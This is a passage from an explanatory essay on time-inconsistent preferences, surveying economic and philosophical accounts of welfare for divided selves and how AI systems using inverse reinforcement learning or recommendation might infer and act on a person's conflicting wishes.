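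In principle, the interests of a person's present and future selves can be compared in money. Suppose her future self would pay $20,000 to prevent a vice that her present self values at $5,000. Banning the vice is then an improvement under the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they do. Rasmusen shows that this criterion can justify a ban for someone who discounts exponentially, provided that she cannot borrow against her future income.

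That result should worry anyone who uses several selves only to explain inner conflict. Suppose a person discounts exponentially, with δ = 0.5 per day. She values exercising at −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 on the day and at −1 the evening before, so she plans to skip it and does. If her self on the day after also counts, at +8, the total is still +5 in favour of making her exercise. Adding up the selves' valuations can therefore overrule a person who never had a self-control problem.

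### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel's main proposal is to respect a person's choices when they are consistent and otherwise to leave the options unranked. An option x is better than y only if she never chooses y when x is available. The time of choosing counts as an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect her choice but that a social planner does not treat as part of the outcome.

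In the standard example with k = 0.2, she chooses the 100 when deciding ten days ahead and the 50 when deciding on the day. She chooses each option in some circumstances when the other is available, so her choices do not rank either as better. Changing the later reward shows for which amounts this remains true.

| Later reward | Choice far in advance | Choice on the day | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
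| 40 | The 50 | The 50 | The 50 is better |
| 100 | The 100 | The 50 | None |
| 160 | The 160 | The 160 | The 160 is better |

Any later reward between 50 and 150 is unranked against the earlier reward of 50. This range is narrower when present bias is weak. Under the beta–delta formula with δ = 1, it runs from 50 to 50/β. The 2025 meta-analysis estimates β at 0.938 for money, which gives a range of 50 to about 53, and at 0.75 for other rewards, which gives a range of 50 to about 67.

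One might try to remove the conflict by counting the date of choice as part of the option, so that "the 50, chosen on the day" differs from "the 50, chosen in advance". Bernheim and Rangel reply that her choices would then be useless as guidance for a planner deciding on her behalf. The planner's options would be "the 50, chosen by the planner" and "the 100, chosen by the planner", and she has never chosen between those.

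They prove that their ranking never forms a cycle, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. They also show that no criterion can rank more options without overruling a choice. Suppose a criterion ranks x above y where theirs does not. Then in some situation she chooses y although x is available, and by that criterion her choice is inferior.

If economists want to say more, they have to discard some of her choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those she made when she misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to London sometimes look left, see no traffic and step in front of a vehicle coming from the right. Their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drug use can damage the brain's ability to forecast rewards when the user sees cues associated with the drug. If so, her choices in the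 presence of those cues depend on faulty forecasts, and her earlier commitments are a better guide to what she wants.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo describe the method as counting only a "fully rational" self. Bernheim and Rangel's test is narrower, because it treats a choice as a mistake only when it rests on a misunderstanding of the options. On the morning of the exercise, the person knows both the effort involved and the benefit. Even if she is impatient, the test gives no reason to discard her choice.

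### Looking for the inner rational agent

In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the practice of correcting people's preferences, which they called "preference purification". They argued that behavioural economists tend to picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. When a person's choices are inconsistent, behavioural economists attribute this to the shell and try to work out what the inner agent would have wanted. Infante and colleagues objected that nobody had explained, in psychological terms, what this inner agent is or how it would form consistent preferences.

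Their main example is a cafeteria customer who takes the cake if it is at the front of the counter, but otherwise takes the fruit. Even with complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control, he may still want the cake more when it is in front of him. His reasoning contains no error to correct, and he may have no hidden preference between cake and fruit for economists to discover.

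The long-run criterion is open to this objection in some cases. In the exercise example, a real person does want, the evening before, to exercise the next day. But in the £60 example, none of the three selves wants to divide the money equally, because each wants the largest share for its own period. Only someone deciding before the first period, when she could not yet spend any of the money, would choose £20 for each. Unless the person was once in that position, economists who use the criterion are respecting the preferences of a self they invented.

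Several years before the critique, Bernheim had avoided part of the problem by defining welfare in terms of choice instead of well-being or underlying objectives. According to the abstract of *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, this approach needs no "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about what people really want. Mitrouchev and Buonomo report that in 2016 he also criticised terms such as "present bias" and "self-control problems" as heavily value-laden, because they imply that exponential discounting is the measure of well-being. He therefore largely agrees with the critics about the long-run criterion.

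Discarding suspect choices brings back some standard of good judgement, but a modest one. We can check whether a pedestrian knows which way the traffic is coming without knowing what a perfectly rational pedestrian would want. The philosopher Daniel Hausman similarly replied to Infante and colleagues that correcting a person's preferences does not require belief in an inner agent. If a diner unknowingly orders a dish containing something she is allergic to, that fact alone is enough reason for a friend to stop her.

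These replies defend correcting misunderstandings, but they do not resolve the case of the person who skips her exercise. Sugden would let her have whatever she wants at the time, because he thinks a continuing person can accept her own changes of mind. A defender of the long-run criterion has to argue that the effort of exercising matters no more today than it would have mattered tomorrow. She may well agree, as she did the evening before. But if she understands the argument and still prefers to stay at home, the defender disagrees with her about how to live, and cannot resolve that disagreement by claiming that she secretly prefers to go.

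## Can a person have one will without one ruling self?

The planner, the earliest self and the long-run preference are all candidates to rule the others, but each needs a further argument for its authority. Several philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a ruler. In their view, a person becomes a single agent through activities such as deliberating, planning or keeping a resolution, and none of the competing selves has to be in charge.

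One example shows how these models differ. In January a woman resolves to stop drinking. In June, at her sister's wedding, a waiter offers her champagne. She is sober and calm, and she remembers the resolution, but she now thinks one glass would be worth having. She may be about to give in to temptation, or she may have changed her mind, and the two would look the same to an observer.

### Why a person has to act as one

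Parfit (1973) argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that being the same person over time consists only of physical and psychological connections, which come in degrees. Where these connections are weak, a past commitment may bind less, because the later self is in some ways like another person. On this view, the more the guest has changed since January, the less her resolution binds her.

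In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1989) answers Parfit by arguing that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent. She does not claim that there is any deeper fact about identity. She imagines the two halves of a brain disagreeing and sending contradictory orders to the limbs. Until they agree, neither can get anything done. After surgeons separated his hemispheres, one man reached to hug his wife with one arm and tried to push her away with the other. Conflicting desires create the same need for agreement, since the guest has only one body and can't both drink the champagne and leave it.

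When a person deliberates, she thinks of herself as choosing between her desires, not as waiting to see which is stronger. This requires a principle of choice that she regards as her own. Because most of what people care about takes years, the principle will usually commit her to a future. Korsgaard reverses the usual order of explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

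Parfit compared a person to a nation. Korsgaard prefers to compare her to a state, which citizens create by adopting a way to settle conflicts and giving certain decisions authority. A state doesn't exist apart from its citizens, and none of them has to rule the rest. By analogy, the guest's principle of choice represents her, whichever month she applies it in. If she has come to think, for reasons she endorses, that she no longer needs to abstain, the change is her own. Korsgaard thinks a person can keep her identity through drastic change, even by surgery or medication, provided she initiates it. But if the guest drinks only because her strongest desire at that moment is for champagne, she has not really chosen.

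This argument shows that the guest needs a principle more clearly than it shows which one she should have. Because she has one body, she can do only one thing with the glass, but drinking and declining both meet that requirement. She could live her whole life by either "I don't drink" or "I drink only at weddings". Korsgaard also concedes that one body could contain a series of agents, each unified only for a moment. Korsgaard rules this out by pointing to the long projects people actually have, but the guest's projects may depend very little on whether she drinks champagne.

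### When an earlier decision outweighs a present judgement

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Michael Bratman (2005) says more about which attitudes have the authority to settle where a person stands. He describes someone who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards, and so adopts a policy of having one glass. At dinner she often prefers to have a second glass just this once, although she still prefers a pattern of one-glass dinners. Bratman argues that because people persist through time, the attitudes that coordinate their thought and action over time have the best claim to represent where they stand. The one-glass policy has a better claim than the preference for a second glass because it guides her across many dinners and the preference concerns only tonight.

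However, people adopt policies because of what they value, so they should normally drop a policy when they come to value something else more. Bratman calls automatic obedience to a policy "policy worship". He uses anticipated regret to explain why the diner may still keep hers. A planner identifies with how she will see things later, so knowing that she would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it can undermine her present preference.

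In a later essay, *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) doubts that a resolution can outrank a present judgement without further support. He imagines someone who resolves in the morning to have one drink at a party, knowing that her judgement will shift once she is there. If she keeps the resolution, she acts against her judgement at the time. If she drops it, her plans no longer connect one part of the day with the next, so neither choice looks like self-governance. Bratman's solution is that she may also care about governing her life over time. If she cares enough, her standpoint at the party comes to favour the resolution, and she can refuse a second drink without acting against herself. Ulysses, by contrast, controls his later behaviour by being tied to the mast, but he isn't governing himself while the Sirens sing.

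Bratman therefore treats the guest's present standpoint as authoritative, but that standpoint includes her plans and her concern to live by them. She can still decisively reject the January resolution if other things matter more to her, and she has a stronger case for doing so if she doesn't expect to regret the champagne.

But regret gives the resolution less independent support than it seems to. If she had never resolved to stop, she might have enjoyed the champagne and forgotten it by morning. If so, she would regret drinking it only because she had broken her resolution, and the regret couldn't explain why she should have kept it. The concern for self-governance has a different limitation, since some people may not have much of it.

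Edward McClennen defended resolutions by what both selves gain from them. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he describes rational people as able to coordinate with their own future selves by following plans they have adopted. Suppose that the guest could have avoided temptation by missing the wedding, and that she ranks the outcomes as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| In January | Go and abstain | Stay at home | Go and drink |
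| At the wedding | Go and drink | Go and abstain | Stay at home |

If she predicts in January that she would drink, she stays at home. This precommitment deprives both selves of something they value, a day with her family. Both would rather she went and abstained, but she can do that only if she can rely on her resolve. McClennen called acting on such a resolve "resolute choice". Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when doing so is best for the two of them together.

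The difficulty is that by the time the waiter arrives, the guest can no longer choose to stay at home. She has already had the benefit of her January resolve, and of the two outcomes left, she now prefers drinking. In Piper's account, McClennen thinks that adopting a rule shapes a person's later preferences to fit it. But if the guest has considered her resolution and still wants the champagne, the resolution hasn't changed her preference.

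In *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier (1994) imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first farmer will retire to Florida after the harvest, so he would gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. Since he knows this, he can't sincerely assure the neighbour that he will return it. The neighbour therefore refuses to help, and both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should judge whole courses of action. He can't plan to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because planning to break it would make the assurance insincere. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it, and Gauthier thinks this is reason enough to honour it when the time comes.

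If the guest's husband stayed with her because she sincerely assured him that she would stop drinking, then by the same reasoning she should refuse the champagne. In Gauthier's theory, she should keep to her course as long as it leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. But that test may be too easy to pass, because in January she could have resolved to abstain except at family weddings. If her husband would have accepted that resolution, and she would have kept it just as well, it was a better course than the one she chose.

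Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests whether a good plan makes the action it calls for good. Someone will pay you a fortune tonight if you now intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink it. If you judge the plan as a whole, drinking seems right, since only a sincere intention earns the money. Many people, including Bratman, think it would be pointless to drink once you have the money. Bratman uses regret to explain why the toxin differs from the party. Afterwards, you would regret having drunk the toxin but not having refused the extra wine.

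### Giving in and changing one's mind

Gauthier allows three grounds for a reasonable change of mind. A person may discover that the original situation was not what she thought, she may find that the present one differs significantly from what she had reason to expect, or her values and priorities may have changed. If the guest stopped drinking because of a diagnosis that proved to be wrong, the first ground applies. The third is harder to apply, because almost any temptation could pass for a change in priorities. Gauthier deferred the question of how to assess such changes.

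In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand contrary desires that the person expects to have. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires, and distinguishes it from acting against one's better judgement. A man who is convinced that he should give up meat, but has never intended to, acts against his judgement when he eats it, but he is not weak-willed. The guest might be weak-willed even though she is doing what she now thinks best. Holton argues that temptation often works by changing people's judgement, so her calm and sincerity do not show that she has changed her mind for a good reason.

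He therefore asks what made her reconsider her resolution. If it was the sight of the champagne, and she had anticipated moments like this when she resolved to stop drinking, she has a strong reason not to reconsider. The reason is weaker if the resolution was trivial and the desire proves far stronger than she imagined, as when someone has resolved to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. She may also revise a resolution that rested on a false belief, unless she rejected the belief only because she wanted a drink. Otherwise the January resolution still represents her will, as long as she does not reconsider it.

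But the guest is already thinking it over. Holton says that once she does, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and abandoning it may be reasonable. So his defence is strongest for a person who never considers the champagne. In *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Liberman raises a related objection to Holton's later work, which treats a resolution as an intention to abstain and a second intention not to reconsider. She argues that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first.

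Holton also argued that willpower is a separate faculty, rather like a muscle. He cited experiments in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates later gave up sooner on a puzzle. The evidence for this kind of fatigue has since weakened. In 2016, a project led by Martin Hagger tested for it in 23 laboratories and found an average effect close to zero. Holton's distinction between reconsidering a resolution and revising it doesn't depend on these experiments.

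*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests how a resolution might still matter once the question is open. The guest can take her disagreement with her past judgement seriously, much as she would if an equally sensible friend thought the champagne was a mistake. How far she should defer would depend on which judgement is more reliable. In January she remembered her hangovers better, but in June she knows what five months without alcohol are like. A change of mind would then be legitimate if she had good grounds for trusting her present judgement more. Bratman doubts that this reasoning will help much at the moment of temptation, because she will then think her earlier judgement was simply wrong.

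### Unity without an authority

Ainslie thinks theories of resolute choice don't explain where the motive to stay resolute comes from. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, he compares keeping one's attention off a temptation to holding one's breath, so the guest could not keep it up for a long afternoon beside an open bar. He also asks what would stop a separate faculty of willpower from supporting the wrong side. In his account, the guest refuses because a lapse would damage her expectation of staying sober. Even her belief that abstaining is better may be part of the bargaining. According to Scott-Kakures, Ainslie suggests that people describe their rules as beliefs about what is valuable because this makes the rules more stable.

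For Ainslie, no part of the guest has the authority to decide for her as a whole. Korsgaard's state has procedures for making authoritative decisions, but Ainslie compares the will to the "will" of nations, which have no government above them. The test for the champagne is whether she can drink it and still expect to abstain afterwards. Her sister's wedding is a rare occasion with clear limits, so drinking there may not set a precedent, whereas "I felt calm and fancied a glass" could apply on any afternoon. An exception that leaves her confident she will abstain in future is the nearest thing in Ainslie's theory to a legitimate change of mind.

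But that test measures how well her rule survives, not whether she had good reason to change it. A woman who reconsidered carefully but lost confidence and relapsed would fail it, while one who believed a flimsy excuse might pass.

Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, extended Ainslie's approach to relations between people. In *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005), he argued that a stable self is largely a social achievement. People need to predict one another, so they encourage each other to develop consistent characters and tell coherent stories about themselves. The guest's resolution would then depend partly on the relatives who know about it and would be surprised to see her drinking. On this view, the character that she and they have come to expect determines what counts as her will, and she succeeds in changing her mind if she can revise that story in a way they can all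 rely on. But other people's need for predictability may not match her own interests. Her family might find it convenient to keep treating her as a recovering drinker long after that description has stopped fitting.

For Robert Sugden, a continuing person can be inconsistent. She regards her past and future actions as her own, whether or not they are what she now wants them to be. The guest who made the resolution may still take the champagne, and she doesn't have to rank these choices to be one person. She speaks for herself each time she chooses, and she needs no special grounds for changing her mind. She may later say that she gave in, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to overrule her.

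Bratman would find this too permissive. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who can't say that either is better. Suppose he decides to stay but later leaves, although nothing has changed. Each decision may express something he values, but Bratman thinks the young man has governed his life less well than if he had stayed. Sugden requires only that both decisions be the young man's own.

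*The Resolution Game* evaluates people's choices from the standpoint of an impartial self that considers two competing motives equally legitimate. By that standard, people break their resolutions too often, but if they can use external commitment devices, they use them too much and end up worse off. Sugden avoids this dilemma because he doesn't have any self judge between the motives.

But a person can accept responsibility for both of her choices and still want help deciding between them. John Cheever knew the drinking was his own, and it disgusted him. If the guest asks her sister whether she should take the glass, the sister learns from Sugden's account only that the decision is not hers to make.

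## Can an AI infer what a divided person wants?

A program that recommends videos or plans someone's week usually has little to go on except that person's past choices. The main technique for inferring wants from choices is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the program learns the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

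The technique can work well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the estimates improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

But the inference depends on an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. The usual assumption is that they choose well apart from random slips:

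probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(α × value of the option)

If α (alpha) is 0, people choose at random. If it is very large, they almost always take the best option.

Suppose the woman in the basic exercise example goes to the gym one day in ten. If staying at home is worth 0 and α is 1.1, the formula implies that going is worth −2 to her. A program that used the formula would stop reminding her to go. But with β = 0.5, going is also worth −2 to her on the day, even though she wanted to go the evening before. The more often she stays at home, the stronger the apparent evidence that she never wanted to exercise. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that misreading them in this way can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping one's initial guess.

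### A café and two doughnut shops

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, developed a method for inferring what people prefer while allowing for preference reversals. In their example, people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This is odd whatever she wants, because an identical doughnut shop was closer to her starting point. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts.

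Evans and colleagues explain both walks by hyperbolic discounting. Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated. When Alice plans, she assumes that at the shop door she will weigh the doughnut against the café as she does now, while both are some way off. Beth predicts her choice at the door by setting the doughnut's delay to zero.

Suppose k = 1 per step, a doughnut is worth 10 and the café is worth 24. The nearest doughnut shop is 3 steps away, the one on the short route is 4 steps away, and the café is 6 steps away by the short route or 8 by the detour.

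| Option | Value at the start | Value at the doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest doughnut shop | 10/4 = 2.5 | – |
| Doughnut shop on the short route | 10/5 = 2.0 | 10 |
| Café by the short route | 24/7 = 3.4 | 24/3 = 8 |
| Café by the detour | 24/9 = 2.7 | – |

Alice sets out for the café and stops for a doughnut. Beth knows she would also stop for a doughnut if she took the short route, so her best option is a detour.

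An observer who knew everything except the café's value could estimate it from either walk. Alice's walk implies a value between 17.5 and 30. If it were lower, she would have gone straight to the nearest doughnut shop, and if it were higher, she would have walked past the second one. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 22.5 and 30. A person who didn't discount at all and walked straight to the café would reveal only that she values it above 10. Chan and colleagues found more generally that most of the biases they simulated could, at some strength, make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the observer had the right model of the bias.

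In practice, an observer doesn't know k or whether someone is naive. Evans and colleagues' program tests many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error, for a naive, a sophisticated and a consistent person. It calculates how likely the observed walk would be under each combination, and from that how plausible each explanation is. If a noodle shop near Beth's route is closed, for example, she may have been heading there because she thought it was open.

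In one test, a person chose doughnuts twice and once took the detour to the café. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, while a version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When 50 people saw the same three walks, 54 per cent said she preferred the café. In another experiment, people who had evidence that the walker liked the café rated explanations involving temptation highest. Those without this evidence more often thought of mistaken beliefs or simple preferences.

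The 54 per cent figure had a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The agreement shows only that the program interprets temptation roughly as onlookers do. Onlookers can be wrong about someone, and Evans and colleagues list as a priority finding a better standard than human judgement.

### Wants and biases that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty is much more general. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, their term for whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including all her biases. Many different pairs lead to the same behaviour. Here are four for a woman who smokes every day and says that she would like to stop:

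| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To smoke, and to say she would like to stop | Perfectly |
| To stop | With strong present bias |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine, whatever she wants |
| The opposite of everything she does | By always picking what she wants least |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't decide between these pairs. Asking her can't either, because her answer is more behaviour that each pair can explain.

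Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. A program for the second row must specify exactly how her bias works, while one for the absurd third row needs little more than a record of what she does. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed twin, with a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. The twin of the present-biased smoker wants to ruin her health, but her planner aims at the opposite of what she wants. This twin predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer.

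Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about twins, assuming a reasonable choice of programming language. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is among the more complicated ones, and support this with evidence of how varied and detailed human biases are. People do manage to interpret one another, often in similar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that an AI would need some too.

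One such assumption is that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, which rules out the reversed twins. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes experiments in which a neural network was trained to learn a person's biases from simulated behaviour, using either this assumption or some tasks in which the person's aims were already known. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracies outweighed the gain.

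Their example of a wrong assumption is a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so she could write it again. People may also choose badly because they are still learning what works. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that an observer can recover such a learner's preferences under some conditions but not others.

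### What stays hidden when the bias is known

Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts may be unable to infer what she wants from her behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2025) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their example, a person loses 1 unit of utility by buying a gym membership and 16 by exercising, then gains 30 one step after exercising. If she is naive and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, she buys the membership but then goes home without exercising. She would do the same if she liked owning a membership, mildly disliked exercise and got no benefit from it.

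| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, when she buys | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 (she plans to go home) |
| Value of exercising, once she is a member | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising without discounting | 14 | −1 |

The two people assign the same value to each option when they choose, so even their random slips are equally frequent. Without present bias, the first would exercise and the second would not. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity arises in almost any setting where actions affect what happens next. So even an AI with a perfect record of someone's behaviour could be unable to apply the long-run criterion to her.

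An offer of commitment would distinguish these two people. If the gym offered, when they bought the membership, to commit them to the session, exercising would be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the first person and −0.5 to the second, so only the first would accept.

Economists face the same problem when they estimate β from records of everyday behaviour. Someone who puts off paying a parking fine may be present-biased, or may be waiting for a more convenient day. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) consider a person who must finish a task by a deadline, where the effort required varies randomly from day to day. They prove that if her chance of acting never falls as the deadline approaches, any values of β and δ can fit the record exactly under some distribution of effort. In one example, a person with β = 1 and a sophisticated person with β = 0.8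 each have 30 days to pay a fine. Their chances of paying are nearly identical every day, and both are just above 73 per cent on the last day.

To estimate β, an analyst has to assume something about the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack imagine an analyst who knows δ and the average and spread of the payoffs, and has to guess only the distribution's shape. In their example, the person has no present bias and the true distribution is uniform.

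| Shape the analyst assumes | Estimated β, if the person is naive |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

Researchers often assume the extreme-value distribution for convenience, since it leads to the formula with α above. Here it suggests more present bias than most experiments have found in people.

Better data help somewhat. Heidhues and Strack suggest asking the person each day how much she would pay for someone else to take over the task. As the deadline approaches, the value of waiting drops quickly if she is waiting for an easier day and more slowly if she is merely impatient. In their example, an analyst learns almost nothing about β from five periods of answers, but can estimate it closely from 20 if δ is already known. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of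 Present Bias and Forgetting*, checked whether a series of deadlines with added penalties would be enough instead. In principle it could distinguish β = 0.8 from β = 1, but the differences in behaviour were too small to be useful. They add that people may also delay because they forget.

Another approach is to look for circumstances that change the future without changing today's costs or pleasures, such as news that a price will rise next month. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that enough such circumstances usually identify both β and δ for sophisticated people. In practice, though, the data give a precise estimate only of β × δ. Someone with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 gives tomorrow the same weight as someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.8, and they differ only in how they weigh later days. Abbring and colleagues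 recommend looking directly for preference reversals and demand for commitment. Such demand needs careful interpretation, however, because the gym members signed contracts both to go more and to go less.

### When more engagement means less welfare

Online platforms have far more data than a parking office, yet many of their users regret the time they spend on them. One explanation is that platforms profit from holding people's attention. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that even a platform devoted to its users' happiness could harm them if it inferred what they want from what they do. They compare such a platform to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep emptying it.

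In their model, a user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and watches one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulses and she moves straight on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay. While she is still interested, each item is worth v on average to the reflective system, and her interest survives each item with probability q. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Once her interest is gone, she leaves at the first item that doesn't appeal to her impulses. On average,

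items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches after she would rather have left. The reflective system foresees all this, so she visits only if the utility is positive. With v = 3 and W = 1, the results are:

| q | p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
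|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Starting from the first row, the platform can lengthen her average visit to five items by offering either things that hold her interest or things that are hard to stop watching. The first change more than doubles her utility, and the second cuts it by two-thirds. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits which has happened. In this example, q and p swap values between the two cases, so the whole distribution of visit lengths is the same, as well as the average.

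If the platform kept raising p because visits kept getting longer, it would reach p = 0.8, where she watches six items and gains nothing. Any further increase would make her quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users. But if more compelling content also tends to be more valuable, engagement and utility can rise together for a while before they diverge.

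Later work makes a similar division. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people as having a rational system that decides whether to engage and an impulsive one that decides for how long. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly record fast emotional reactions. *Compass* (2026) addresses this problem with a video feed that asks people about their reflective preferences as they scroll and keeps adjusting the recommendations to match.

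### Knowing the preferences but not which one counts

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could credit the user with two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the reflective system's preferences as her actual ones. The utilities in the table therefore leave out whatever the impulsive system gains. An average of 1.5 items per visit appeal to her impulses in the first row, and 3.75 do in the third. If each of these items added 1 unit of utility, the totals would be 4.5 and 4.75, and the more compelling feed would be slightly better for her, though it is much worse by the reflective system's standard alone. Even exact values of p, q, v and W would not determine whether the platform should count the impulsive system's gains.

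An AI can be uncertain about a person in two ways. It may not know what she prefers at different times, and better questions or a longer record can reduce this uncertainty. It may also know all her preferences but not which has authority, and more data of the same kind won't resolve that.

The 59 per cent that Evans and colleagues report is a probability of the first kind, the chance that the café has the higher utility before discounting. In the version with numbers, an observer who knows that the café is worth 24 and a doughnut 10 also knows that Alice prefers the café at the start and the doughnut at the door. The observer has nothing more to learn about her, at least for this choice. Evans and colleagues chose to call the undiscounted ranking her preference when they set up the model. Skalse and Abate point out that with any discounting except exponential, there is no unambiguous sense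 in which one course of action is better than another.

A program could treat the second uncertainty as if it were part of the first by assigning a 60 per cent probability to "she really wants to exercise" and waiting for evidence. But if she goes to the gym more often next month, this may show only that her present bias has weakened or that exercise has become easier, not that her evening preference had authority all along. Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions have to address both uncertainties. Assuming that people are fairly good at pursuing their aims helps an observer work out what those aims are, while assuming that present bias is a mistake gives one set of aims priority.

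Some researchers have recently tried to keep the conflict visible. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests AI agents on 541 cases in which the stored information about a user conflicts. In 121, the user takes up a habit, drops it and tries again, so no single entry shows what she does now. In another 227, the conflict is between sources, such as the user's own account and her observed behaviour. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that combining the layers of a person's preferences into one objective favours whichever layer is easiest to observe. On a video platform, that would usually be her clicks.

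*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) goes further and models a person who has several priorities, all of them authoritative. Researchers often learn preferences by making people choose between two options, which can distort the answers of someone whose priorities conflict. Under this model, letting people say they are undecided could greatly reduce the number of questions needed. That would help with someone who feels torn when she answers, but the woman in the exercise example would not hesitate either time. She would give one answer in the evening and the opposite answer the next morning.

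## What should an AI do when a person's wishes conflict over time?

An AI agent that knows a person's conflicting wishes still has to decide what to do. Suppose an agent can order and pay for things on a woman's behalf. On Sunday she tells it to block takeaway orders, even if she asks for one later. On Thursday night she tells it to order a curry. She is sober and remembers what she said on Sunday. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with nearly the same case, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food.

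Suppose the curry gives her 6 units of pleasure that evening and 8 units of displeasure later, from the money spent and how she feels the next day. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, she values it at 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 on Sunday and 6 − 0.5 × 8 = +2 on Thursday.

### Obeying or refusing

An agent that follows her latest instruction leaves her in charge of her own dinner and doesn't need a theory of what she really wants. She may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that a friend has just arrived. But this policy makes Sunday's request pointless, because the agent lifts the block on the very occasion she set it up for. *SwitchTube* (2026) gives the example of Apple's Screen Time, which lets people dismiss their own time limits by tapping "Ignore Limit".

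Enforcing Sunday's instruction gives her the help she asked for when she foresaw Thursday, which she can't easily get otherwise. But she can't have foreseen everything. Suppose a friend is visiting, so the meal brings 10 units of pleasure instead of 6. Had she thought of this on Sunday, she would have wanted an exception, since the meal would then have been worth 0.5 × (10 − 8) = +1 to her. The table gives the results by the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1.

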